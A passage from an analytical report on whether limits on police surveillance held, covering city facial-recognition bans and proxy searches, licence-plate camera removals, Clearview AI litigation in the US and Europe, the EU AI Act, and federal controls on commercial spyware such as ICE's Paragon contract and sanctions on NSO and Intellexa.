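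A city can check invoices to see whether its police have bought software, but a search that someone else ran as a favour does not appear in its accounts. In Austin, evidence of such searches came from public records requests and confidential sources. In San Francisco, it came from the police department's own report, which Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, passed to the newspaper. Kade Crockford, of the ACLU of Massachusetts, points out that even an honest department may struggle to tell whether an outside tip came from facial recognition.

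### What the bans changed

The known breaches still suggest that the bans had some effect. Officers in Austin and San Francisco turned to other agencies because they had no approved system of their own. Buying software requires a budget, a contract and a signature, all of which a council can check. Alameda's exception also separates buying the technology from using another agency's. An assistant city manager explained that FBI software might help in an emergency, but that the city would not pay for the technology or directly seek it.

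The number of known searches is also small, at 13 in Austin over about 21 months. New York's police reported 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019. Austin's force is roughly a twentieth the size, so at New York's rate it would have made around 860 requests in 21 months. Even if only one search in ten appears in the emails, Austin's total would be about 130, or 15% of the number expected at New York's rate.

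But this comparison makes the ban look more effective than it was. New York has a specialist unit for face searches, and many forces without a ban search much less often. The Austin records mainly cover one neighbour that helped. A proper test would compare the same department before and after its ban, but neither city has published the figures for this. The evidence for a large fall in routine searching is stronger than the evidence for any precise percentage.

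A ban probably reduces mistakes overall by reducing searches, but the searches that continue despite it may be more error-prone than those it prevents. A department with its own system can train its analysts, keep a log and require a second opinion. A detective who gets an emailed picture from another town has none of these checks. At least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, had sued over wrongful arrests involving facial recognition by 2024, according to MacMillan, although those cases mostly show the danger of relying on a match, with or without a ban.

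### The case for letting police search

Police and their supporters say that the bans leave serious crimes unsolved. New York's police reported that their 2019 searches produced 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases and 66 in rape cases. A possible match is only a lead, and the figures do not show how many cases detectives would have solved without the technology, but they suggest that it is often useful.

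The Austin searches also led to arrests. One detective replied, "That's him! Thank you very much," after Leander sent him photos, and prosecutors later charged the man in them with aggravated assault. Another search identified a suspect in an armed robbery. He says he is innocent, while prosecutors say he has the same hand tattoo as the robber. In San Francisco, all five searches failed, so obeying the ban would not have hurt those investigations, but five cases are too few to generalise from.

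In New Orleans, supporters credit Project NOLA with contributing to a pronounced drop in crime. Violent crime fell in many American cities in the same years, so the drop alone is weak evidence. Sena made a more personal argument, telling The Markup that the worst thing he could do was hold on to a potential match. An officer in his position may find it easier to picture a particular victim than the people a ban protects.

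Some opponents of bans would accept strict rules instead. When San Francisco voted in 2019, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that good oversight could ensure appropriate use (Fortune, 2019). New Orleans adopted rules of this kind in 2022, limiting the permitted purposes and requiring reports to the council, and Project NOLA's alerts began within a year. Permission with conditions is therefore no easier to enforce than a ban, but officers who can use facial recognition lawfully have less reason to break the rules.

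Fortune also cited a 2016 Georgetown Law study which found that police could search databases holding the faces of about half of all Americans. A city can't empty those databases or stop nearby agencies from using facial recognition. Its ban therefore depends on officers not asking those agencies to run searches for them.

### How long the bans lasted

New Orleans loosened its ban after less than two years. In 2025, the breach reported in the Project NOLA story led council members to propose going further and legalising live face recognition, but they withdrew the plan.

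Virginia reversed itself even faster. In 2021 the legislature barred local police from using facial recognition unless a later statute allowed it. Legislators passed that statute the next year, permitting searches for a list of purposes with software that scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests. Vermont's 2020 ban also applies until the legislature authorises use, and it has lasted much longer, though legislators added an exception in 2021 for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. Exceptions are likely to begin with crimes against children, because few legislators want to defend a ban in such cases.

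San Francisco has kept its ban but weakened the rules around it. The ban is in a chapter of the city's Administrative Code that also requires departments to get the Board of Supervisors' approval before they use other surveillance technology. Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, lets the police use a new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy, and then continue unless the board disapproves. It also exempts police drones and public safety cameras from the chapter, on certain conditions. The ban is still in the code and applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, but it is less clear than in 2019 whether a face search on an exempt police camera would break it, because the camera is exempt from the chapter that contains the ban. Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that in July 2026 the board was due to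 consider another bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

Milwaukee's 2026 moratorium has a weaker legal basis than any of these. The police department adopted it after public opposition, without a council ordinance. Under a 2023 Wisconsin law, the police chief sets department policy, and the common council needs a two-thirds vote to change it. The chief could therefore lift the moratorium without the council's approval.

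### Cities that removed their licence-plate cameras

In autumn 2026 two cities went further with another technology, automated licence-plate readers. These cameras record the plates of passing cars, and police can search the records to see where a car has been. Many cities bought them from Flock Safety.

In August 2026, Tempe, Arizona, stopped sharing data from its own license plate cameras with other agencies and opened a public website about the system. About two weeks later it switched the cameras off, cancelled its contract with Flock, the supplier, and said it would not look for another. Audits had found no misuse in Tempe, according to *Tempe is latest city to plug on Flock license plate readers* (Stone, 2026). The mayor, Corey Woods, said the cameras had helped officers but "the risk of misuse is too great". Other Arizona communities had reported problems, and at least seven had dropped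 Flock or planned to.

A city that cancels a contract can sign another, so some council members wanted a law. The police chief and council members disagreed over the proposal (Adams, 2026, *Tempe councilmembers, police chief at odds over proposed ALPR ban*). On October 15 the council passed it by 6 votes to 1. The ordinance forbids city agencies to obtain or use plate readers. It also forbids them to query other people's plate systems or data, according to The State Press' *Tempe passes Arizona's first ALPR ban, citing privacy concerns* (2026). The ban on queries prohibits the searches by proxy that the weaker face recognition bans allowed.

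To win votes, the sponsor, Bobby Nichols, accepted wider exceptions. The ordinance now lets other cities give Tempe plate data it has not requested, and it makes exceptions for joint investigations, search warrants and subpoenas. One council member said the first draft would have made crimes that cross city boundaries harder to solve, and that the changes won her vote. The ACLU of Arizona found the exceptions too vague, especially on subpoenas, but urged the council to pass the ordinance anyway. The chair of the county Libertarian Party said the council had "butchered" it, and asked that police publish every use of plate data under the exceptions. Vice Mayor Arlene Chin, who cast the only vote against it, agreed with its aims but thought a wholesale ban was short-sighted.

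San Diego's city council voted unanimously on November 16 to end its Flock camera programme, five months after voting to keep it, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a community group's repost of a public radio report. Opposition had grown after the first vote, and in October a council committee voted to end the contract. The public then learned that the police department's internal affairs unit had used the cameras to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Two more council members withdrew their support, which gave opponents enough votes to override a mayoral veto.

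The police did not accept that they had broken any rule. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that, according to the police, internal affairs had used the cameras in six misconduct investigations, each about a specific allegation, and department policy allowed this. San Francisco's code likewise exempts internal investigations of city employees from its general surveillance rules. A rule on use is only as narrow as the purposes it permits. San Diego's council learned what its rule allowed after officers had tracked the woman.

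The council could act quickly because San Diego reviews its surveillance technologies every year and can withdraw permission for any of them. Opponents did not have to prove a breach in court or get a new ban passed. At the same meeting the council voted 5 to 2 to end its "smart streetlights" programme, but renewed dozens of other police technologies. The council could restore the cameras at a later annual review, whereas Tempe's council would have to repeal an ordinance.

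Other cities kept their cameras but tightened the rules. San Francisco added safeguards in September after its Human Rights Commission found gaps in oversight, though the city did not adopt all the commission's recommendations (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation*). Scottsdale, next to Tempe, passed an ordinance in December that restricts how police use the cameras (Ryman, 2026, *Scottsdale adds new rules for police license plate reader cameras*).

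It is too early to know whether the two removals will last, but they should be easier to check than a face search ban, because anyone can see whether a camera is still on a pole. Removal also leaves neighbours with less to search, since Tempe's cameras no longer record anything. A city that bans face searches can't remove the pictures in the same way, because they are in state, federal and company databases. Cars from Tempe will still pass cameras in other cities, so the limit on requests is still needed.

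### Audits, excluded evidence and lawsuits

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance requires each department to report every year on how it used and shared surveillance data, on complaints and on violations, and requires the city's controller to audit compliance. Without the reporting requirement, the five searches might never have become public. But the searches took place in 2020 and 2021, and the board did not receive the summary until 2023. The police department also wrote the report itself, so it would omit anything that officers did not record.

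A useful check would be to compare Austin's case files with a list of searches, which Clearview or Leander could in principle produce. Clearview's list alone would be misleading, because it would show a Leander officer using a Leander account. Leander would also have to record who requested each search, and Austin's council has no power to require that.

Police would probably notice the exclusion of evidence more, since it can lose them a conviction. Excluding only the match would achieve little, because prosecutors seldom offer it as evidence. They rely on evidence it led to, such as a witness picking the suspect out of a line of photos. The rule would have to cover that later evidence too, and police could still say, as they did in the San Francisco gun case, that officers had recognised the suspect independently. A court can test that claim only if the defence knows a search took place,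 so exclusion depends on a duty to disclose. Boudin said he was wary of prosecuting cases that might rest on a forbidden search, which suggests the remedy could have an effect before trial.

Private lawsuits need the same disclosure. In San Francisco, an affected person can sue the city after giving written notice, and can recover legal costs if they win. Since the December amendment took effect in January 2020, a person has no claim if the department corrects the violation within 30 days. That rule makes sense for a camera that is still running, but a face search is over in seconds, and a department might "correct" it by promising not to do it again. The ordinance provides for court orders but not damages, so lawsuits pose little threat to the city.

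Portland's rule for private businesses is tougher. An injured person can claim their losses or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. That can make a lawsuit worthwhile even when the harm is hard to measure. None of the city bans discussed here sets similar damages for violations by the city's own police, and if one did, the city's taxpayers would pay them.

A national law could also address neighbouring cities. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Democrats in Congress first introduced in 2020, would stop federal agencies from using the technology until Congress authorised it. It combines several of these remedies. Federal authorities could not use information from an illegal search as evidence, and people harmed by such a search could sue. The bill would also deny certain federal police grants to states and cities without similar limits,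 which would put pressure on places like Leander as well as Austin. Crockford told The Markup that a federal restriction would work best. Congress has not passed the bill.

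## Did restricting the sellers of facial recognition work better?

Restrictions on sellers have affected who can buy face search software, but they have done little to reduce police use of it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their own sales in 2020, when most American police forces already bought from other companies. In 2022 Clearview AI agreed to give up most private customers in the United States, but it kept its police customers. European regulators went further and ordered Clearview to delete the faces it had collected, but the company has mostly fought or ignored the orders.

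### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised

The three companies made their announcements within days of each other in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a strong national law, according to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020). Amazon declared a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, hoping that Congress would use the year to write rules. Congress has not passed such a law.

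Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. It remains in the service terms that AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing arm, updated in May 2026, but those terms are narrower than the original announcement. They bar police departments from using one feature, face comparison, in criminal investigations, and they exempt searches for missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports, based on archived copies of the terms, that the limit to criminal investigations first appeared about two weeks after the announcement.

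The wording mattered in January 2024, when the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find things like weapons and nudity in images. Amazon said nothing in the disclosure showed a breach, but neither Amazon nor the department clarified whether the FBI could use facial recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The term "police departments" may not include the FBI, because the same AWS terms set conditions, such as staff training and a public notice, for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. Those conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency. In Britain, a former employee has sued Amazon, alleging that it sold Rekognition to police there. Amazon says it has kept its promise (Biometric Update's *AWS says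 it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*).

IBM's promise was even more open to interpretation. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that lets immigration officials and the police match fingerprints and, at a later stage, faces. Three years earlier, IBM had said that this kind of face matching, which compares one photo against a whole database, was the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance. In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, IBM told Wilding that the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system cannot process video and so cannot pick faces out of a crowd.

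Microsoft's restriction seems the firmest because it controls access. Customers must register for its face identification service, and Microsoft approves only certain customers and uses. In mid-2025 Microsoft still said that American police departments were strictly prohibited from using the service. Quartz reported that Microsoft has also banned facial recognition by or for those departments on the service through which it sells OpenAI's models.

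Amazon's and Microsoft's limits have lasted longer than Virginia's ban or New Orleans's, though either company could end its own by editing a web page. The limits probably cost the companies little. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CNN at the time that the three companies were not very significant players in this market. He said that for the specialist firms, facial recognition was "their bread and butter".

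### Who kept selling to the police

Clearview, the Japanese firms NEC and Ayonix, Germany's Cognitec and Australia's iOmniscient told CNN or announced publicly that they would keep working with police. A year earlier, Gartner had counted more than 80 vendors worldwide. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put Clearview's police customers in the United States and Canada at 2,400 and NEC's at 20 agencies. The counts may not be comparable, because police officers could get a Clearview trial account without their employer's knowledge, but they suggest that the three withdrawals changed little.

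Police use of Clearview then grew. Its chief executive reported a total of one million searches in March 2023 and two million about a year later, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. If both figures are running totals, police ran about as many searches in that year as in all previous years combined.

### Clearview's settlement in Illinois

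People who sue under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one without proving financial loss. A company that illegally collected face scans from a million residents could therefore owe $1 billion or more. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under the act.

The ACLU sued in May 2020 to change Clearview's conduct, along with groups representing, among others, survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers. The settlement did so in several ways beyond the sales bans described earlier. Clearview had to stop giving trial accounts to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge. It had to let Illinois residents upload a photo to block their faces from search results, including those police see, and spend $50,000 advertising the option. For five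 years it also had to try to filter out photos taken in or uploaded from Illinois, though photos of Illinois residents taken and uploaded elsewhere could still get through.

The settlement's five-year terms should end around May 2027. Until then, Clearview can't rely on the Illinois act's exemption for contractors working for state and local government. After that, it can offer its database to the Chicago police again unless the legislature closes the exemption, though the city could refuse to buy. It can also sell to the few kinds of private business that the act exempts, such as banks, and stop filtering out Illinois photos. The nationwide bar on most private customers is permanent.

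Outsiders would struggle to spot a breach. The ACLU's list of the terms mentions no independent auditor, so the plaintiffs would probably learn of a forbidden account only from a leak or a public records request. The best public sign of compliance is that in 2025 the judges in a British court case described Clearview's customers as public and private bodies working in national security or criminal law enforcement. That is consistent with Clearview having left the wider private market, but the judges were not examining its American sales.

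The settlement did not cover federal agencies or police in other states. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview in September 2025, and Customs and Border Protection signed one for $225,000 in February 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Federal agents in Chicago may therefore use a database that the city's police may not. The Customs and Border Protection contract requires Clearview to report every month who logged in and how many searches they ran (Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*). This suggests that a supplier can produce the kind of record that city auditors lacked if a customer asks for it.

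Other people sued Clearview for money in a federal class action, and the settlement offered them a stake in the company instead of cash. A federal appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges said that someone representing the nationwide class should have agreed to such "meager" benefits before a court approved the deal. The threat of damages helped win limits on sales, but the class has received no compensation from this deal.

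### Fines and deletion orders in Europe

European regulators acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both laws cover foreign companies whose use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory.

| Country | Year | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete |
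| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | Stop collecting and delete |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million, under appeal | Stop collecting and delete |
| Austria | 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for not complying | Stop the violations |

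The fines in the four EU countries come to nearly €96 million, but the regulators seem to have collected little of this. Clearview has argued that the GDPR does not apply to it and that it has no office or customers in the EU. It called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The French regulator added its second penalty because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, said that EU authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could put the managers at risk when they travel to Europe, even if the company keeps no money there. In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article from 2026, Vlačihová judged that Europe's enforcement tools were still working badly in this case.

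Part of the difficulty is that American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines, so a European regulator has to find the company's assets in Europe or fine a customer there. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview. In 2023, a British tribunal found that Clearview served only agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors. The GDPR may therefore have helped close the European market to Clearview, but it has not stopped the company from collecting images of Europeans' faces.

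### The British appeal

In Britain, Clearview contested the fine, and a tribunal ruled in its favour in 2023, reasoning that the law did not cover its work for foreign police and security agencies (DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025)). The regulator, the Information Commissioner, appealed and won in October 2025. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), monitoring behaviour can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that someone else might later use to profile an individual, even if no person is watching. The tribunal also held that the law covers a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

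Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 19–21 October 2026 (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview says that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that its processing does not relate to its customers' monitoring. If it loses the second point, it argues that work for foreign states falls outside the law. To win, it needs the first point and one of the other two. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, replies that only a state, not a private contractor, can claim state immunity.

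The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If the regulator wins, the case returns to the lower tribunal, which has so far decided only whether the regulator had the power to act. More than four years after the fine, no British court has ruled on whether Clearview broke the law. Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company says a deletion order could end its business, which gives it a strong reason to keep fighting.

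### Why the American settlement got further

Clearview accepted limits in Illinois but resisted them in Europe. The obvious explanation is that European courts have less power over the company. An American judge can punish it for breaking an order, and it cannot easily leave the United States, where its main customers are.

But the two sets of demands also differed. The Illinois terms made Clearview give up customers it could do without but let it keep the police, while the European orders targeted the database itself. Clearview also negotiated the Illinois terms, whereas the European regulators imposed theirs. A company might well obey an order that does its business little harm and resist one that does a lot, wherever the orders come from. An American order to delete every face that Clearview had collected without consent would better test the courts' reach, but the ACLU's list of terms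 contains nothing so broad.

Neither approach stopped Clearview's database from growing. The company had about 3 billion images in early 2020, claimed more than 10 billion faceprints when it settled in 2022, and had more than 60 billion images by February 2026. These figures come mostly from Clearview, which has a commercial reason to advertise its size, but nothing in them suggests that the European orders slowed its collecting.

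### The AI Act's two bans

The EU's AI Act is meant to stop such databases earlier, by banning the AI tools that build them through untargeted scraping. Unlike the ban on live police scanning, this one has no exceptions for serious crime. But it may not cover an American company that scrapes European faces for American police. The GDPR can apply to such a company because the people in the photos are in Europe, whereas the AI Act mainly covers systems supplied or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. The ban should work better against a European start-up that wants to copy Clearview, or a police force that wants to build its own database.

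The ban on live scanning applies to police forces that European courts can reach, but it allows more exceptions. Police may scan crowds to look for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must first permit this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start scanning and apply for approval within 24 hours. The rules for searching recorded footage later are looser.

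In 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act, because attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes the Act lists. The law's legality under the Act may depend on whether comparing still images from street cameras with an official database soon after the event counts as live scanning.

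The Act's fines, of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, have been available only since August 2025, so there has been little time to enforce either ban. They are a serious threat to a company that does business in Europe. But the Act lets each country decide how far regulators may fine public bodies, so a government that wants live scanning can also limit the penalty its police would face.

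## Did limits on buying and selling spyware hold?

Governments have tried to limit who buys and who sells commercial spyware, and neither limit has held well. The main American rule on federal buyers is still in force, but US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) approved a spyware tool under it without showing Congress how the tool qualified. Trade restrictions and lawsuits badly damaged NSO Group, a leading seller, but other sellers carried on. More countries seem to have access to spyware now than when the restrictions began.

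Commercial spyware is software that secretly takes data from someone's phone or computer. Private firms sell it, mainly to governments. The most advanced products infect a phone without its owner clicking anything, and can then switch on the microphone or copy messages from encrypted apps such as Signal, since a phone has to decrypt a message to display it. Attacking an up-to-date phone usually requires a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Zero-days are expensive and lose most of their value once the maker fixes them, so customers need a supplier who keeps finding or buying new ones. That should make spyware easier to control through its sellers than face search, where an old database stays useful for years.

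### What Executive Order 14093 forbids

President Biden's *Executive Order 14093* (White House, March 2023) forbids federal agencies to make "operational use" of commercial spyware if they determine, from credible information, that it poses a significant counterintelligence or security risk to the US government, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. Agencies may use products that pass this test, although people often describe the order as a ban on spyware.

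Under the order, a product may be a security risk if a foreign government has used it to break into American officials' devices, or if its seller leaks government information or answers to a foreign power that spies on the United States. To judge the risk of improper use, an agency must consider whether a foreign government has used the product, or anything else from the same seller, to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents. It must also consider what the seller did about any abuse, such as cancelling a contract.

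Before an agency uses any commercial spyware, a senior official must certify that the product does not pose these risks. Only the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency can do this. Only the Attorney General may delegate the job, and only to the Deputy Attorney General. The agency then notifies the president's national security adviser and normally waits seven days. The same officials can waive a ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances when no alternative is feasible, but they must tell the president within 72 hours.

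Another clause bars an agency from asking a third party to use spyware that the agency has found too risky to use itself. Similar requests to third parties weakened city bans on police face searches.

The order still leaves a lot out. It binds only federal agencies, so a state police force could buy a product that the FBI may not use. It exempts testing and research, which would arguably have allowed the FBI's trial of Pegasus, NSO's spyware, in 2020 and 2021. It also covers only remote access, not tools that extract data from a phone an officer is holding. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reports that ICE has set aside $96 million over five years for such tools from Cellebrite, an Israeli company. That is 48 times the value of the spyware contract that became the order's first public test.

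### ICE's contract with Paragon

Paragon Solutions, a company founded in Israel, makes spyware called Graphite. ICE, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), signed a contract with Paragon's American subsidiary 18 months after Biden's order. EPIC's *Letter to DHS re 2024 Paragon Contract* (2024), signed by dozens of civil society groups and individuals, gives the contract's early dates, and NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) gives most of the later ones.

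| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2024 | ICE signs a $2 million contract with Paragon without inviting other bids |
| October 8, 2024 | The government decides to stop work on the contract while it checks compliance with the order |
| Late 2024 | Israeli media report that AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, has bought Paragon to merge it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company |
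| August 30, 2025 | The Trump administration lifts the stop-work order |
| January 20, 2026 | ICE closes out the contract |
| April 1, 2026 | ICE tells Congress that it has approved the purchase and use of a tool, which it does not name |
| May 2026 | DHS says that ICE has no relationship with Paragon or the company that bought it |

The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the signing of the contract to August 30, 2025, but that was the reactivation of the 2024 contract.

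In early 2025, while the contract was on hold, WhatsApp found that someone had targeted about 90 of its users with Graphite, including journalists and activists. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, confirmed that some of the targets were Italian journalists and activists. Paragon told the newspaper Haaretz that it had ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies after they declined its help in finding out whether they had used the spyware against a journalist.

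### Did the administration drop the order or comply with it?

President Trump did not revoke Executive Order 14093, and in April 2026 ICE told Congress that it was complying with the order. The "Biden Order" in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *ICE to Gain Access to Spyware After Biden Order Dropped* (2025) is the stop-work order on this one contract, not the executive order.

Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered another explanation, that Paragon's sale to an American firm reportedly let ICE get around an order banning spyware under foreign control. But under the order, control by a foreign person counts as a risk only if that person is engaged in spying on the United States. How foreign governments have used the product also counts, so Graphite's record in Italy is relevant no matter who owns the company. If officials believed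 that the sale settled the matter, they misread the order.

ICE could have made a respectable case without relying on the sale. The order directs agencies to consider whether a seller cancelled contracts after abuse, and Paragon says it did. An Italian parliamentary committee also concluded in 2025 that the intelligence services had acted lawfully in monitoring the activists, although it could not explain the targeting of the journalist. An official might have concluded from this that the remaining risk was not significant.

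No public evidence shows that an authorized official certified the tool. Access Now, a digital rights group, pointed out at the time that reactivating the contract did not mean the government had finished its compliance review. The closest evidence is a letter of April 1, 2026, in which ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote that he had himself "certified" the tool under the order (ICE, 2026). But the head of ICE is not one of the six officials who may certify spyware. The Secretary of Homeland Security is, and may not delegate the task. Unless the Secretary signed a separate certificate, ICE did not follow the order's procedure. The administration did not revoke the order or show that it had complied.

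### Is ICE still using Paragon's spyware?

ICE's $2 million contract with Paragon is over. Contracts are normally closed out after the work ends, so the closeout doesn't suggest that anyone found a breach. DHS says ICE has not signed another contract with Paragon, and Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), an NPR report, found no contract between ICE and REDLattice in federal records. But a third party could supply the same software as part of a larger package, and DHS would not tell NPR whether ICE still had access to Paragon's tools.

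Several accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Access Now says that ICE told Congress it had used Paragon's tools in drug cases, and *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans* (Starks, 2026) reports that the agency has acknowledged working with Paragon. Public procurement records show a contract, but the April letter does not name a company. It says that Lyons approved a tool's "procurement and operational use" by Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, and that any use "will comply" with the constitution. This evidence shows that the branch had permission to use a tool and probably that it bought one, but not that an agent has hacked a phone.

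As of late 2026, ICE has approved at least one commercial spyware product, and its only known spyware contract has ended. Nobody outside the government can say which product ICE approved or whether the agency still has it.

### Who could check

The order requires agencies to report their spyware purchases and uses to the national security adviser every year and to send their risk findings to the Director of National Intelligence, who issues a classified assessment twice a year. It requires no report to Congress or the public. It sets no penalty for violations and, like most executive orders, gives nobody a right to sue.

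With this design, enforcement depends on what the president wants. In October 2024 the White House stopped the contract eight days after ICE signed it and about a week after WIRED reported it. In August 2025 the next administration allowed it, although the contract and the order were the same and Graphite's known record had worsened.

Members of Congress have tried to find out more, with little success. Rep. Summer Lee (2026) and two colleagues asked DHS in October 2025 for its legal analysis, targets and policies, and received Lyons's two-page letter six months later. In July 2026, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026), wrote that the committee's staff had been asking for a briefing since December without a substantive answer. He asked how often ICE had used Graphite against Americans and requested the notices that the order requires. In August,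 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to review all federal hacking. They noted that the government publishes annual reports on wiretaps but none on hacking.

Journalists have done slightly better by suing. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reports that in the first release of documents, ICE found 673 pages and handed over 77, most of them heavily redacted. One of Paragon's documents describes the work as supporting the enforcement of "immigration and customs laws", a much wider purpose than the fentanyl trafficking and terrorism in Lyons's letter. The company also promised to help customers minimise "the risk of exposure and attribution". A city council might find evidence of a face search in an email, but spyware is designed to leave few traces, so a target may never learn of the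 hack or be able to challenge it.

### The case for letting agencies buy

DHS told NPR (2026) that this kind of technology helps it arrest murderers, drug dealers and child sex offenders while respecting civil liberties. Some computer security experts have for years made a stronger argument for police hacking. Criminals use encrypted apps, and governments have responded by pressing companies to weaken encryption for everybody. Breaking into one suspect's phone with a warrant puts far fewer people at risk than weakening everyone's encryption.

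Maria Villegas Bravo, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that American purchases support a market whose products foreign governments use for invasive surveillance. A seller that keeps a software flaw secret also leaves everyone else's phone vulnerable. The objection about supporting the market applies mostly to buying from commercial firms, since an agency that builds its own tools doesn't fund a company that also sells to repressive governments. But the agency would still have to keep the flaws secret, and tools built for governments get stolen too. This year a court sentenced a former senior official at the defence contractor L3Harris for stealing hacking capabilities that the company had developed for the federal government and selling them to a Russian buyer.

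The order takes a middle position by letting agencies buy spyware only from sellers whose products have a clean enough record. The chance of American contracts is meant to reward good behaviour. Paragon's conduct gives this theory some support, since the company marketed itself as the ethical firm in the business, sold only to approved governments and dropped Italy. But its screening did not prevent the abuse, and WhatsApp found the targeting before Paragon acted.

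### Blacklisting NSO

In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, on its Entity List. The department said NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists and activists, among others. American companies now need a licence to export goods, software or technology to either firm, and Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that the department will refuse applications by default.

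A listing limits what a firm can buy from the United States, but it does not forbid an American agency to buy the firm's products or an American investor to buy the firm. The executive order covers purchases by agencies, and NSO would struggle to pass its test. In 2021 Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware to hack the iPhones of at least nine State Department employees, the kind of security risk the order describes.

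No comparable rule covers investors. In 2022 L3Harris held talks about buying NSO's technology but gave up after the White House objected. In October 2025 NSO, which was still on the Entity List, confirmed that an American investment group had acquired it, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars. Later that year NSO made David Friedman, who had been President Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then his ambassador to Israel, its chairman. NPR reported in May 2026 that the status of the purchase was unclear.

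NSO aims to sell to the American government. It said in a court filing that it was "reasonably foreseeable" that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency would use Pegasus, and Friedman has said he expects the administration to be open to the idea. The company has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in Washington since 2020. In May 2026 Rep. Summer Lee (2026) asked the Commerce Department for all its communications about the purchase and about any government use of the product.

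### Sanctions on Intellexa

Intellexa is a group of companies behind the Predator spyware. Its founder, Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, built the business first in Cyprus and then in Greece. In July 2023 the Commerce Department added four of the group's companies, in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia, to the Entity List.

The Treasury went further than a listing in 2024 and imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, several associates and more of the companies. Sanctions freeze any assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with those named, and foreign banks often refuse them as customers too.

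In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of the associates but kept them on Dilian. It described the removals as the normal result of the associates' petitions and said that the three had shown steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Two months later a Greek court convicted one of them in connection with Predator abuses in Greece. The conviction concerned earlier conduct, so it doesn't prove that the claim of separation was false, but it does make the Treasury's decision look hasty.

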